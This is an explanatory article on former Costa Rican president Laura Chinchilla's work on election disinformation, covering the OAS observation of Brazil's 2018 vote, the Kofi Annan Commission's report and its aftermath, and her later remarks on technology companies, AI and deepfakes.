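# Laura Chinchilla on AI, disinformation and the defence of democracy

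## Who is Laura Chinchilla, and what did she see in Brazil's 2018 election?

Laura Chinchilla Miranda is a political scientist and politician who was president of Costa Rica from 2010 to 2014, the first woman to hold the office. She has since worked largely on elections and democracy abroad. In October 2018, she led a team of international observers at Brazil's presidential election and warned that voters were receiving false content on a huge scale through WhatsApp, a private messaging service. Disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread on purpose, has been one of her public subjects ever since.

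Her background is in policing and the courts. She was vice-minister of security from 1994 to 1996, minister of security until 1998, a member of the Legislative Assembly from 2002 to 2006, and then first vice-president and minister of justice until 2008, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Laura Chinchilla*. She has also advised American, United Nations and Inter-American Development Bank programmes on reforming judiciaries and police forces. The Club de Madrid (2026), a forum of democratic former heads of state and government, lists open and digital government, police reform, childcare and marine conservation among the policies she championed as president. Since leaving office, she has held academic posts at Georgetown, Cornell, the University of São Paulo and the Tecnológico de Monterrey. She was the Club's vice-president from 2018 to 2023, sat on its board in 2024 and 2025,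 and became its president on 1 January 2026.

The World Economic Forum calls Chinchilla chair of both the Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age and the Kofi Annan Foundation. The title to use is "chair of the Commission", which she led in 2019. The Foundation title probably comes from confusing the two similar names.

### The observation missions

The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, sends teams of outside observers to follow elections at the host country's invitation and report on them publicly. Chinchilla has led at least four of these electoral observation missions. Her team's report on Mexico did not mention false content, but the one on Brazil three years later had a section on it.

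She had 58 observers in Mexico when it elected its lower house and nine state governors on 7 June 2015. The OAS's *Report to the Permanent Council* describes their concerns about campaign communication, which were about broadcasting: a flood of 30-second advertisements, and reporters' fear of penalties if their coverage happened to favour a candidate. The report does not mention disinformation.

The OAS observed a United States election for the first time on 8 November 2016. Chinchilla's team of 41 gave fake news two sentences in its sixteen-page *Report to the Permanent Council* (2017). The team wrote that people spreading fake news had found "a fast and highly effective means" of doing so on social media, and noted the debate over whether platforms (services such as Facebook that carry and rank what users post) should filter it. The team made no recommendation on filtering.

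Chinchilla was to have a team of 39 observers from 14 countries for Paraguay's general election of 22 April 2018, according to MercoPress's *Tag* page for her name. *Lo que nos piden desde afuera* (Najenson and Sánchez-Gómez, 2023) compares the OAS and European Union reports on that vote. Both missions were broadly positive. The EU mission recorded fraud allegations that circulated on social networks three days after the vote and that two parties endorsed. It is unclear whether the OAS mission also addressed false content.

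### Brazil, August to October 2018

Brazil had never received an OAS observation mission. MercoPress's *OAS Observation Mission Visits Brazil ahead of October elections* (2018) reported that the organisation had sent more than 255 missions to 27 other countries since 1962. Chinchilla was already spending part of the year in São Paulo, where she held a visiting chair at the university.

The campaign had largely moved online, partly because the electoral rules gave most candidates only seconds of airtime. Jair Bolsonaro, the far-right former army captain who won, had seven seconds of television advertising before the first round, as Chinchilla noted in *How Much Is Fake News Influencing Latin Elections?*, a set of expert comments the Inter-American Dialogue published after the vote. He made up for it on social media, where he had far more followers than his rivals.

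She gave her first warning at the first round, on 7 October. Panamá América reported in *Derecha brasileña lidera con un 49 %, según el primer escrutinio parcial* that false news on social networks worried her most, because it could cast doubt on "the credibility of the elections" as well as harm the candidates. She said she fully trusted the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazilian elections, and praised the electronic voting machines, whose reliability Bolsonaro had questioned. Hoaxes had also used the OAS. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, described in its *#ElectionWatch* series how faked magazine covers carrying a false statement by an OAS official named Icaza spread on WhatsApp. Icaza had to tell Brazilian newspapers that there was no reason to suspect electronic voting.

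Bolsonaro won 46 percent in that round, and Fernando Haddad, of the left-wing Workers' Party (PT), won 29 percent. In mid-October the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that business owners were paying for bulk WhatsApp messages against the PT. Bolsonaro called the story fake news, and the police were still investigating it in mid-December. Haddad's coalition asked to see the observers, and Chinchilla met him in São Paulo on 25 October, three days before the runoff.

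Reports of what Chinchilla told the press that day differ slightly. The headline of Mello (2018), *Spread of fake news in Brazil unprecedented, says OAS*, is more definite than the quotation in the article, which says that the phenomenon "may be the first of its kind". New America's *How False News Haunted the Brazilian Elections* (2018) has "perhaps unprecedented". She was less cautious about WhatsApp. An AFP story, published by The Express Tribune as *Fake news a 'constant worry' in Brazil vote, say OAS observers* (2018), quoted her as saying that this was the first time "we've seen" the service used to spread fake news in a democracy. She said observers had been watching for false stories since the 2016 American election but "weren't prepared for" their move from public networks into private ones.

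Her remark is plausible as a description of what she and her colleagues had seen on their missions, but doubtful as a claim about democracies in general. WhatsApp had already limited message forwarding in India and had been accused of aiding misinformation (false content, whether or not anyone means to deceive) in several countries, as the media scholar Silvio Waisbord pointed out in the same Inter-American Dialogue discussion.

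Both camps had sent her complaints, and she passed both sets to the authorities. But by 25 October she had met Haddad and not Bolsonaro's team. Q Costa Rica, in *Costa Rica's Laura Chinchilla Criticized In Brazil Prior to Historic Election*, described her as one of the targets of criticism in a country split almost in two. A claim also circulated that the OAS was auditing the election and meeting only the PT. CIMPLE, a database of fact-checks, lists a Brazilian check of 27 October that found the claim not credible. The OAS was not auditing the election, though the part about the PT had some basis in her meeting with Haddad.

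After Bolsonaro won the runoff on 28 October, the mission published its preliminary findings under the title *A Missão da OEA parabeniza o povo brasileiro que votou em paz* ("The OAS mission congratulates the Brazilian people, who voted in peace"). Thirty specialists and observers had worked in Brazil for this round and six more had watched the voting abroad; the total over the two rounds was 83. The mission wrote that false content, which it attributed to followers of different political camps, had intensified after 7 October and spread to WhatsApp. In its view, Brazil differed from other countries in the use of encrypted systems for mass distribution. It did not estimate the volume or say which candidate gained from it.

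Much of that passage is praise. The court had opened a website to rebut false stories. In a phone call a few days before the runoff, WhatsApp told the mission that it had removed hundreds of thousands of spam accounts, started legal action to stop companies sending bulk messages, and developed a label for forwarded messages. The observers recommended teaching people to judge what they read online, involving the parties and their supporters in the effort, and making the court's consultative council on the internet and elections a permanent forum. They did not ask for a new law on false content or for weaker encryption.

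Others on the scene were harsher. Global Voices, in *Will fake news carry Brazil's favored far-right candidate to victory?* (2018), had reported that the same council had met twice since the court announced it in December 2017, the second time after the first round, and that the court had never approved any directives on false information. The mission also wrote that the platforms, including WhatsApp, had worked closely with fact-checkers, and it thanked the agency Aos Fatos by name. Tai Nalon, the founder of Aos Fatos, told New America that WhatsApp "at no point showed itself willing to sit down and talk" with fact-checkers. The mission may have been courteous partly because observers need their hosts' goodwill, but that does not explain the disagreement over WhatsApp, of which Nalon, not the mission, had first-hand experience.

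The OAS also observed Brazil's 2022 election, with a mission led this time by Rubén Ramírez Lezcano, Paraguay's former foreign minister. The mission again raised disinformation, along with polarisation and attacks on electoral institutions, in its *Missão de Observação Eleitoral da OEA apresenta seu relatório preliminar* (2022).

### Why false content on WhatsApp is hard to trace or rebut

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it, so the company carrying the message can't read it. A public post, by contrast, can be tracked and answered. Three days before the runoff, a video appeared on Facebook claiming that Haddad's party was distributing obscene baby bottles to nurseries. Within 48 hours a rumour-checking site reported that it had more than 3 million views, and fact-checkers debunked it a day before the vote. People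 could see who had posted it and how many views it had, and they could reply to it. Once somebody copies such a video into a WhatsApp group, it no longer has a visible author or a public view count, and a correction reaches the people who saw it there only if somebody in the group posts one. Pablo Ortellado, who studies information access at the University of São Paulo, told New America that WhatsApp is private and yet a means of mass dissemination, so "you can't know if a misinformation campaign was launched", let alone answer it or find out who is responsible.

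WhatsApp messages can reach a mass audience through groups. Each group could hold up to 256 people in 2018, so a user who belonged to ten full ones could in principle reach about 2,500 people with a few taps, and each of them could forward the message to their own groups. Phone plans added to this spread, because many Brazilian operators let customers use WhatsApp without using up their data allowance, while opening a news site to check a story did count against it. Yaso Cordova, a researcher at Harvard, estimated that about 70 percent of Brazilians had such plans.

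Chinchilla also pointed to trust, saying on 25 October that WhatsApp "gives people confidence, because it's your closest acquaintances who share the news", according to Mello's report. The Atlantic Council's analysts came to think that this trust mattered more than secrecy. Their later article, DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* on WhatsApp in Brazil, compared what circulated there with what circulated on Facebook and Twitter and found the same stories: rigged voting machines, moral panic about schools, the PT as a communist party. People had not used the cover of encryption to spread more blatant material, and Bolsonaro himself had amplified many of the stories in public. Encryption therefore explains why nobody could count or answer the messages much better than it explains why people believed them.

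### What researchers counted in the groups

Researchers could join the WhatsApp groups that are open to anyone with the invitation link. The best-known figures come from Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, working with the University of São Paulo and the Federal University of Minas Gerais. They monitored 347 public groups with 18,000 members and more than 850,000 messages. Lupa's director, Cristina Tardáguila, reported in the Inter-American Dialogue discussion that they then checked the 50 most-shared images and found that four were entirely true.

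The result is startling but narrow. It covers only 50 images, chosen because they had spread furthest, so it can't show what share of the 850,000 messages was false. The other 46 images were not all inventions, since DFRLab described the most-shared images as false or out of context, and the second category includes real photographs with misleading captions. One photograph that circulated showed a starving man, supposedly in Venezuela, but came from Syria. The groups' 18,000 members were about one in 6,700 of WhatsApp's 120 million Brazilian users. Most of the groups supported Bolsonaro, because more of the known public groups did. Family and workplace chats, where trust is presumably highest, were out of reach. The figure of 8 percent accurate content that Ortellado gave to New America looks like the same four images out of 50, so it is probably not a separate finding.

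In the monitored groups, users shared one message more than 700 times in a single day. It claimed that the electoral court had cancelled 7.2 million votes, but that was the number of voters who had cast null ballots. An image of a cheque for 68 million reais, supposedly a bribe for the PT, appeared 114 times on 23 October. Over the final weekend, fewer than 50 fact-checkers debunked 50 false posts in 48 hours.

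It is harder to say who was behind the traffic. The Atlantic Council concluded in *Principais conclusões* (2019) that disinformation in Brazil often spread organically, with ordinary users passing it on through encrypted messaging. *Folha*'s story pointed to paid bulk messaging, and DFRLab mentioned research suggesting that automation had sped up the spread. These can all be true, because a paid message needs people willing to forward it to get beyond its first recipients.

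### From exposure to votes

In the Inter-American Dialogue discussion in October 2018, Chinchilla called what had happened a "misinformation tsunami" and used the word "unparalleled". The evidence supports her that a great deal of false content was in circulation, but nobody could establish that it was unparalleled, because nobody could measure the network. Her claim was about scale, and whether the content changed the result is a separate question. Tardáguila, who had the best data, wrote that it was "still too early to measure the impact" on people's final decision, and Waisbord thought we might never know for certain. Cordova did believe that misinformation had helped to elect Bolsonaro, but listed it together with exhaustion over violent crime and an evangelical population that felt ignored, and didn't estimate how much any of them contributed.

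To measure how exposure to false messages affected votes, a researcher has to know who saw a message, whether they believed it, and how they would have voted without it. The group studies address only the first question, and only in part. Someone who joins a pro-Bolsonaro group through a public link has very likely chosen a candidate already, so a thousand false messages there may have changed no votes. They may also have kept wavering supporters from switching and led them to persuade relatives, and researchers can't tell which happened from message counts alone.

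The timing also gives some reason to doubt that the surge on WhatsApp won Bolsonaro the election. By the mission's account, the surge came after 7 October, when he already led by 17 points, so it would not explain that lead. This evidence is weak, since observers who were not looking at private groups could easily have noticed the traffic late, and hoaxes about the voting machines were circulating on WhatsApp by the day of the first round.

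Chinchilla went further in her foreword to the Atlantic Council's *Disinformation in Democracies* (2020) than she had in 2018. She wrote that the 2018 Latin American elections had shown how digital technologies can spread false content "in ways that can impact political decision-making and electoral outcomes". This is reasonable as a statement of risk, but the Brazilian studies had counted messages and checked images, and did not measure whether these changed any votes.

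## What did the Kofi Annan Commission find and recommend?

The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age, an international inquiry chaired by Chinchilla, first met in January 2019, less than three months after Brazil's runoff. Its report, *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* (2020), concluded that social media worsens existing political divisions but does not create them. It recommended that governments require platforms to disclose who pays for political advertising and to share data with researchers. The European Union has since written both requirements into law, though not necessarily because of the report. The report also proposed an international convention on interference in other countries' elections, but governments have not taken this up.

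### Origin and members

Annan, the former UN Secretary-General, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018 that he planned to convene a commission, according to O'Brien in *Elections and Democracy in a Digital Age*. He had mediated in Kenya after the flawed election of 2007, when violence brought the country close to civil war. In her foreword to the report, Chinchilla traces his concern with elections to that experience. He also thought the debate about technology focused too much on Europe and the United States. In an article in the Taipei Times (2019), Chinchilla wrote that Annan wanted to sound the alarm for countries with few means to defend themselves.

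Annan went to Stanford University in May 2018 to recruit members, as the Freeman Spogli Institute's *FSI scholars join high-level commission on democracy in the digital age* recounts, but he died that August, before the work began. The eleven remaining members included Chinchilla, her vice-chair Yves Leterme, a former Belgian prime minister, and the secretary-general, Stanford political scientist Stephen Stedman. Alex Stamos had been Facebook's chief security officer. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, led Social Science One, a project to give academics access to Facebook data. Toomas Hendrik Ilves had been president of Estonia during its rise as a digital state, and Ernesto Zedillo had been president of Mexico. The others were Noeleen Heyzer from the UN, Megan Smith from the US government, Ory Okolloh from technology investment and William Sweeney from election assistance.

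The commission's members consulted experts and officials in Brazil, Mexico, Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and India, met internet companies, and commissioned research papers on Latin America, Africa and Asia. Persily wrote the framing paper, *The Internet's Challenge to Democracy* (2019). Opinions at the consultations differed. In *The Impact of Digital on Elections and Democracy in West Africa*, Leterme described a meeting in Abidjan in April 2019 at which a Beninese broadcaster said that people "don't trust governments; they trust Facebook". Facebook's representative argued that social media gave independent news to people who had grown up with state propaganda, and about half the room seems to have disagreed. By October, members were presenting early findings in Austria, Brussels and Athens, according to the Kofi Annan Foundation's annual report, *A Year of Transition* (Anton, Brack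 and colleagues, 2020).

Chinchilla chaired the Commission, wrote the foreword and presented the results in public. Stedman supervised the research and helped to draft the report, with large contributions from two doctoral students, Laura Jakli and Samantha Bradshaw. The report's findings are the Commission's, so it would be wrong to quote them as Chinchilla's own words.

### The five threats

The Commission was mostly concerned with affective polarization, in which supporters of one party dislike and distrust supporters of another. Its main argument was that polarization in the United States has risen steadily since the 1970s, long before social media. The Commission blamed partisan cable news and talk radio for worsening it. It also cited a ranking of 178 countries by how respectful and factual their public debate is. The United States came 98th, close to India (102nd) and Brazil (117th)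 and far from Norway (1st).

This argument shows that social media did not start the trend, but not how much it has added since, and studies conflict on that question. Twitter users with politically mixed contacts in Germany, Spain and the United States tended to become more moderate over time, but other researchers found that partisans grew more polarized after seeing opposing views. One study found that YouTube's recommendations leaned slightly towards radical videos, while another attributed the growth of such videos to demand. The Commission called this research inconclusive, yet its executive summary lists the claim that social media "exacerbates and intensifies" polarization among the findings it was confident in.

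On hate speech, the Commission reported that government operatives in Myanmar had flooded Facebook with calls for the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, which contributed to the displacement of 700,000 people, and that rumours on WhatsApp had incited lynch mobs in India. In an Amnesty International poll in eight democracies, 23 percent of women said they had experienced online abuse or harassment at least once. The Commission linked this to elections through the idea of mutual security, which holds that candidates accept defeat because they trust the winners to let them compete again. Threats and hatred destroy that trust, so one defeat looks permanent and cheating or violence becomes more tempting.

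The Commission presented Kenya as its hopeful case. Between September 2012 and May 2013, a period that included a presidential election, monitors recorded nearly 6,000 instances of hate speech, more than 80 percent of them on Facebook. Civil society groups texted peace messages to 65,000 Kenyans and promoted nonviolence through a popular television show. The election passed without a repeat of the violence that followed the 2007 vote, and the Commission credited these groups. They may well have helped, but the Commission had no comparable election without such a campaign, so it could not tell how much.

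The Commission was wary of tougher laws on speech. Under Germany's NetzDG law of 2017, platforms faced fines of up to 50 million euros if they left up clearly unlawful posts for more than 24 hours after a complaint. The Commission feared that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe, and noted that Russia and Venezuela had already passed laws modelled on it.

In its chapter on disinformation, the Commission was more cautious than much of the commentary of the time, writing that democracies are not "drowning in disinformation". One study estimated that the average American adult saw and remembered a single fake news article before the 2016 election. Another estimated that 27 percent of Americans, or 65 million people, were exposed to at least one. A third, which counted conspiratorial and extremely partisan material as "junk news", found that American Twitter users shared as much of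 it as professional news. These results are compatible because the researchers counted different things.

The Brazilian figures also depend on where researchers looked. Junk news made up only 1.2 percent of what Twitter users shared about the 2018 election. For WhatsApp, the Commission relied on Agência Lupa's check of 50 images. It overstated the result by writing that only four contained factual information, when Lupa had counted four as *entirely* true. The Commission acknowledged that there was very little research on how exposure to such content affects people.

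The Commission took the benefits of online political advertising seriously. It is often cheaper than television, which helps poorly funded candidates, and it has made small donations easier to raise. But a campaign can also make hundreds of versions of an advertisement and send contradictory ones to different groups without anyone outside those groups knowing. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, bought more than $100,000 of Facebook advertisements around the 2016 American election. Most were about divisive subjects such as immigration, guns and police violence rather than the candidates.

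The same agency's unpaid material went much further, and the Commission said it reached more than 126 million Americans. That figure counts everyone the posts could have influenced, whether or not they did. The Commission was also worried about consultancies that sell manipulation across borders. Its best-known example, Cambridge Analytica, had misused Facebook data and worked on elections in Nigeria, Kenya, Trinidad and Tobago and elsewhere, but the Commission thought people had largely overstated how well the firm's psychological profiling worked. Ilves was less careful when he presented the report in Munich. He told von Hein (*Study*, 2020) that the firm had seen its plan work in Kenya and then used similar methods across the Atlantic. But one of the two Kenyan elections took place in 2017, after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election.

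### Why the Global South?

At the launch, Chinchilla's main message was that the Commission had looked at the Global South, whereas most attention had gone to Western countries. In the Kofi Annan Foundation's press release, she described the Global South as a place "where new democracies or those in transition are particularly vulnerable" but where promising developments were also under way. She presented the Commission's work in Geneva on 24 January 2020 as a way of restoring "lost trust" in democracy, according to Marcucci's *How to Strengthen Democracy in the Digital Age*.

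The Commission found that digital propaganda works best where people already distrust each other and the media are partisan. It should therefore do most harm in countries with a lot of both, including many newer democracies. Some of these also have a history of electoral violence and courts too weak to punish those who incite it. The platforms made matters worse by expanding into countries such as Myanmar and Sri Lanka without considering how people there might use their products. Their moderators often did not know the local languages or politics, and their automated filters worked less well outside English.

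This is plausible, but it is an inference. The Commission said that most of the studies it could draw on came from the United States and Europe. It also lacked an index of how vulnerable each election is, which would have let it compare countries, and building one was among its recommendations. Its leading example of a vulnerable country was the United States. The evidence fits a claim about polarized countries with low trust better than a claim about the Global South as a whole, particularly as the Commission reported that confidence in the press had risen in Asia and Oceania over three decades. Its paper on Latin America found that social media tended to "amplify prior patterns rather than create new ones".

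### AI and deepfakes

The Commission wrote little about AI in its report. It mentioned a crudely edited video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. It warned that deepfakes, which use AI to simulate a person's face, movements and voice, "might further change" the information people see, and proposed that candidates pledge not to use deepfakes. It also described AI as a way to refine advertisements, an unreliable aid to moderators, and a technology that carries the biases of the people who build it.

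The Commission did not discuss generative AI, which the public hardly knew in January 2020. The pledge would still cover much of what such AI produces, since it extends to any "falsified or fabricated materials". It would not bind anonymous users who have not signed it.

### The recommendations

There are thirteen recommendations, some with several parts. Sorted by who would have to act, the main ones are these:

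| Who should act | What the Commission asked for |
|---|---|
| Governments | Define political advertising in law and require disclosure; compel platforms to share data; fine platforms that fail to label automated accounts; teach media literacy; agree a convention on foreign interference; certify campaign consultants |
| Platforms | Give users a choice about seeing political advertisements; sell them only to those who pledge honest campaigning; hire experts in local languages; have people review posts before they spread widely; work together against disinformation |
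| Election authorities | Build expertise in cybersecurity; call in international emergency teams when they need help; work with fact-checkers and the press |
| Civil society and its funders | Build the vulnerability index; counter hate speech before elections; help to write codes of conduct for consultants and sellers of voting equipment |

The Commission recommended requiring platforms to publish each political advertisement with the buyer's real identity, the price and the criteria used to choose its audience. A journalist or rival could then see if a party was promising opposite things to different voters. The Commission also wanted a legal minimum audience size, to stop campaigns from targeting very small groups. It called for a ban on digital political advertisements for at least the last 48 hours before an election, when opponents have too little time to answer a false one.

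It is hard to define which advertisements are political. A law that covers only advertisements about candidates would miss most of the Russian advertisements of 2016, while one that covers any political topic could include a razor company's advertisement that refers to sexual harassment, or a newspaper's paid promotion of its own reporting. The Commission described this problem well but did not offer a definition. It said only that legislators should write one, rather than the companies that profit from the advertisements.

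The Commission recommended that governments compel platforms to give certified academic institutions **access to data**, with privacy protections. Researchers need to know who saw or engaged with what, and when, to test the claims the Commission could not settle, and only the platforms have those records. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Experts Publish Recommendations to Safeguard Democratic Elections Around the World*, Stedman explained that a voluntary scheme would not be enough because Social Science One, the project Persily led with Facebook, had moved so slowly that the researchers "have lost patience".

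The proposed **convention on foreign interference** would distinguish legitimate help, such as training political parties or supporting civil society, from unlawful meddling. Defenders of Russia's conduct say that Western democracies do the same thing when they fund such work abroad, and the Commission thought the best reply was for democracies to spell out the difference. The Commission did not define the difference itself, which is the hard part. A convention among democratic governments would not bind the states the Commission was most worried about, although it might make their conduct easier to condemn. The Commission also backed an existing G20 norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, and asked governments to treat voting technology as critical infrastructure.

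### Facebook and Twitter among the funders

Facebook and Twitter helped to pay for the Commission. The other funders were the Austrian Federal Chancellery, the Open Society Foundation, the United Nations Foundation and William H. Draper III, a private donor. Anton and colleagues reported that companies gave the Kofi Annan Foundation 672,000 Swiss francs in 2019, or 17 percent of its income. That figure covers all the Foundation's programmes, so we can't tell from it how much the two platforms gave the Commission.

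The Commission's funding created an obvious conflict of interest, though it seems to have attracted little published criticism. The Foundation addressed the issue in advance in *The Kofi Annan Commission on Elections and Democracy in the Digital Age*, saying that the funders had no say in the findings, that none of them was a member of the Commission, and that a mix of donors would encourage "constructive engagement" without compromising independence.

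The report mostly supports this. The Commission wrote that the large platforms had denied evidence of harm and run smear campaigns against critics, and it called for laws that both companies had reason to dislike. Stedman was blunter in his Stanford interview, attacking Facebook for letting American politicians pay for advertisements containing lies while hundreds of its staff worked against disinformation in Brazil and India. Funding can also influence what a commission leaves out, which is harder to check. The Commission did not propose breaking up the large platforms or changing their advertising business, even though it described their algorithms as designed to hold attention and raise advertising revenue.

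Much of it also depended on the companies' goodwill, since nothing would compel them to hire local experts, review posts early or enforce the candidates' pledge. When asked why platforms would agree to this, Stedman replied that they had a choice between worsening polarization and protecting democracy, and that many of their employees were alarmed. He was appealing to their conscience, but the Commission's own account of their past behaviour gives little reason to expect that to work. Stamos gave a better example in Munich, where he said that Facebook had worked with Germany's cybersecurity agency in 2017 and deleted thousands of fake accounts before the election. He had run Facebook's security, so he knew the case first-hand but was not neutral. The example also comes from a rich country with a capable state.

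Stedman also had doubts about the Commission's proposal to teach digital literacy. He said that teaching it badly could make citizens distrust good media as well as bad, and that people in a polarized country would fight over who decides which is which.

### What became of them by 2026

The Kofi Annan Foundation had planned six months of advocacy, but Covid-19 cut it short, according to its *Building Resilience* (2021). The Foundation's *WEBINAR* announced that Chinchilla would speak at an online event with Mexico's electoral institute on 29 May 2020. The event was to cover how Latin American countries could use technology to protect elections during the pandemic. Later, the Foundation urged candidates in Kenya's 2022 election to sign a pledge on their conduct online, and developed a version of the vulnerability index to predict electoral violence. *Elections & Democracy in the Digital Age*,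 also from the Foundation, lists both projects and a study of AI's effect on elections.

Social media companies moved towards the Commission's advice on political advertising, then partly away from it. Facebook let users opt out of political advertisements in 2020, which the Foundation welcomed as in line with the report, though it did not claim that the report had caused the change. Twitter stopped taking candidates' advertisements in late 2019 but reversed that policy in 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk.

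The European Union went furthest in legislating. Its Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, defines political advertising broadly, to include messages designed to influence legislation as well as votes. It requires a notice showing who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. It also restricts the personal data that advertisers may use for targeting, but sets no minimum audience size. Disclosure was meant to make political advertising honest, but Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the rules unworkable and stopped carrying political advertising in the EU. Poorer candidates therefore lost, on two of the largest services, the cheap publicity that the Commission had thought useful to them.

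Platforms have restricted researchers' access to data, while EU law has expanded it. Twitter ended free access to its data feed for researchers in 2023. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow how posts spread, and offered a more restricted replacement. The EU's Digital Services Act gave researchers a right much like the one the Annan Commission had asked for. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator, which checks the project and can then require a very large platform to hand over internal data. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros, partly for an inadequate advertising archive and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right covers only research into risks within the EU, so it does little to fill the gap that most troubled the Annan Commission,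 the lack of data on Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The convention on foreign interference does not exist. The Foundation's nearest equivalent is *Model Commitments for Advancing Genuine and Credible Elections*, a set of standards for elections in general that is voluntary for governments. The Foundation drew it up from existing norms and good practice with the Carter Center and three other organisations that support or observe elections.

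## What has she said about AI, deepfakes and the duties of technology companies?

Chinchilla's most detailed writing on AI is a newspaper article from January 2019, almost four years before the launch of ChatGPT. It named four digital threats to elections, including deepfakes. Her later statements are mostly about technology companies, and she wants them to obey laws made by elected bodies. She seems to have published little on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request).

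### The four threats of 2019

She wrote the article for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers, in the month the Kofi Annan Commission first met. The Taipei Times was one of the papers that ran it.

She began with consultancies that sell election interference. They were already telling clients that fake news and microtargeting (sending different messages to narrow groups of voters) could swing a vote, and they were studying the 2016 American election for methods. She expected them to work for any party, and gave the example of a Senate race in Alabama where supporters of the Democratic candidate were accused of using such tactics.

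Her next concern was home assistants such as Alexa and Siri. A search engine returns links that a user can compare, while a home assistant reads out one answer. She thought people would search and question less as a result, and that a few companies would gain even more power over what people believe.

To explain deepfakes, she asked readers to imagine fabricated footage of Iran's president telling his military chiefs to prepare an invasion of Israel. Such a video could spread around the world before anyone had checked it. She also feared that "overall trust in video will decline" as fakes become common. Viewers who know that footage of a president can be faked have reason to doubt genuine recordings, and a politician caught on camera can claim the footage is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

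The last threat was **encrypted messaging**, which she had encountered in Brazil. She granted that encryption protects people who fight for their rights under "murderous authoritarian regimes", and she did not ask for it to be weakened. She complained that it hides where rumours come from, which makes it hard to tell how much people use WhatsApp to manipulate elections. This was more careful than when she spoke of an "unparalleled" tsunami three months earlier. She also blamed WhatsApp's anonymity, which is less accurate, since every account is tied to a phone number.

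Neither the article nor her March 2019 foreword to the Atlantic Council's *Disinformation in Democracies* offers remedies. In the foreword, she wrote that governments, companies, civil society and the media did not yet fully understand the problem or agree on what to do, and that laws were falling behind the technology. She also asked how a society can protect freedom of expression while it fights disinformation, but did not answer the question.

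### What she has proposed since 2023

In *Democracia y pandemia* (2023), a lecture published by Mexico's electoral institute, she described an "infodemic" that came with the rapid growth of social networks and deepened the damage Covid-19 did to democratic institutions. She was concerned about polarised debate and closed bubbles of opinion. She also called digital technology a great opportunity for democracy and considered the lack of it a harm. She said almost half of Latin America's children had no connection at all during what she called an educational blackout.

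She made her strongest statement on the duties of companies in *World turned upside down*, a blog post written before a November 2025 summit of European and Latin American countries. It was published by the EU-LAC Foundation, which promotes ties between the two regions. She objected to the "undue power" of technology companies to override governments that try to contain malicious content, and called it unacceptable that large firms had disregarded or pressured authorities in both regions. She did not name the cases, but X's dispute with Brazil's Supreme Court fits her description. The court blocked X across Brazil from 30 August to 8 October 2024, after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country.

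Chinchilla said technology companies are "not above the law" of the countries where they operate. She said countries should agree on international frameworks for these companies and listen to them while doing so, but that "only democratically elected bodies have the legitimacy" to set the limits. She accepted that technology is hard to regulate and that too many rules can hold back productivity and innovation.

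She mentions AI in only one sentence of the post, asking Europe and Latin America to promote frameworks for governing it "like the Global Digital Compact". UN members adopted that agreement in September 2024. It led to an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but it is not binding, so companies do not have to follow its calls for them to act responsibly. That makes it a weak instrument if she wants companies to answer to the law. European regulation, which she also recommends as a source of lessons for Latin America, is much closer to what she describes.

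Chinchilla supported her case by claiming that disinformation and misinformation had ranked for two years as the most severe global risk in both the short and the long term. She was right only about the short term. The World Economic Forum's surveys for 2024 and 2025 ranked them first over a two-year horizon but fifth over ten years, behind several environmental risks. The surveys also measure experts' concerns rather than actual harm.

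A shorter Spanish version, co-signed by Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia, appeared in the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio on 7 November 2025. In *Democracia*, Turk and Chinchilla (2025) blamed the "unregulated power" of technology companies for worsening disinformation and repeated the call for rules on AI. They left out the passages on firms that pressure authorities and on elected bodies, so those two points are hers alone.

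As president of the Club de Madrid, Chinchilla has continued to discuss technology, mostly as one topic among several. Its effect on democracy was among the topics at her first press breakfast in January 2026, according to Club de Madrid's *Laura Chinchilla meets with the press in Madrid*. In June she told Lilienström (2026), in *Laura Chinchilla Miranda, Former President of Costa Rica*, that digital governance is a global public good, like health or a stable climate, which countries need new ways to protect and pay for. ChatGPT came up in that interview only as a joke about her private life. Cabrera's *Chinchilla ve un régimen cubano "agónico" y pide sostener la presión* reports that in November, around a Grupo IDEA forum with AI as a theme, she urged young people to distinguish truthful information from authoritarian propaganda.

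Her statements offer little policy on generative AI. In the blog post, the joint article and the June interview, she does not say whether AI-made content should be labelled, what a chatbot should do when a voter asks about candidates, or whether a model's developer should be held responsible for what people make with it. She also does not say when a platform should be liable for a user's post, the question legislators and courts have spent most of their time on.

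### Deepfakes in recent elections

A case in Buenos Aires resembled her Iranian example. On the night before the city's legislative election of 18 May 2025, accounts on X spread a fabricated video of former Argentine president Mauricio Macri. In it, he appeared to announce that his party was withdrawing its leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and to ask people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. The city's electoral court ordered X to remove the video, but campaigning had already stopped by law and voting was about to begin. Adorni won and Lospennato came third. Opinion polls had already placed her behind both of the candidates who beat her, so we can't conclude that the video decided the order.

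Forgers tried the same trick in Ireland that October, with a faked news broadcast that showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won a few days later with 63 percent of the vote, so a late deepfake can evidently fail, at least against a candidate who is far ahead.

Events in Honduras illustrate her other fear. About a month before the general election of November 2025, the attorney general opened an investigation into recordings in which figures from the opposition National Party supposedly discussed tampering with the result. They said the audio had been fabricated with AI. If it was in fact real, the existence of deepfakes had given them a way to deny it. Most voters could not find out, and probably believed whichever side they already trusted.

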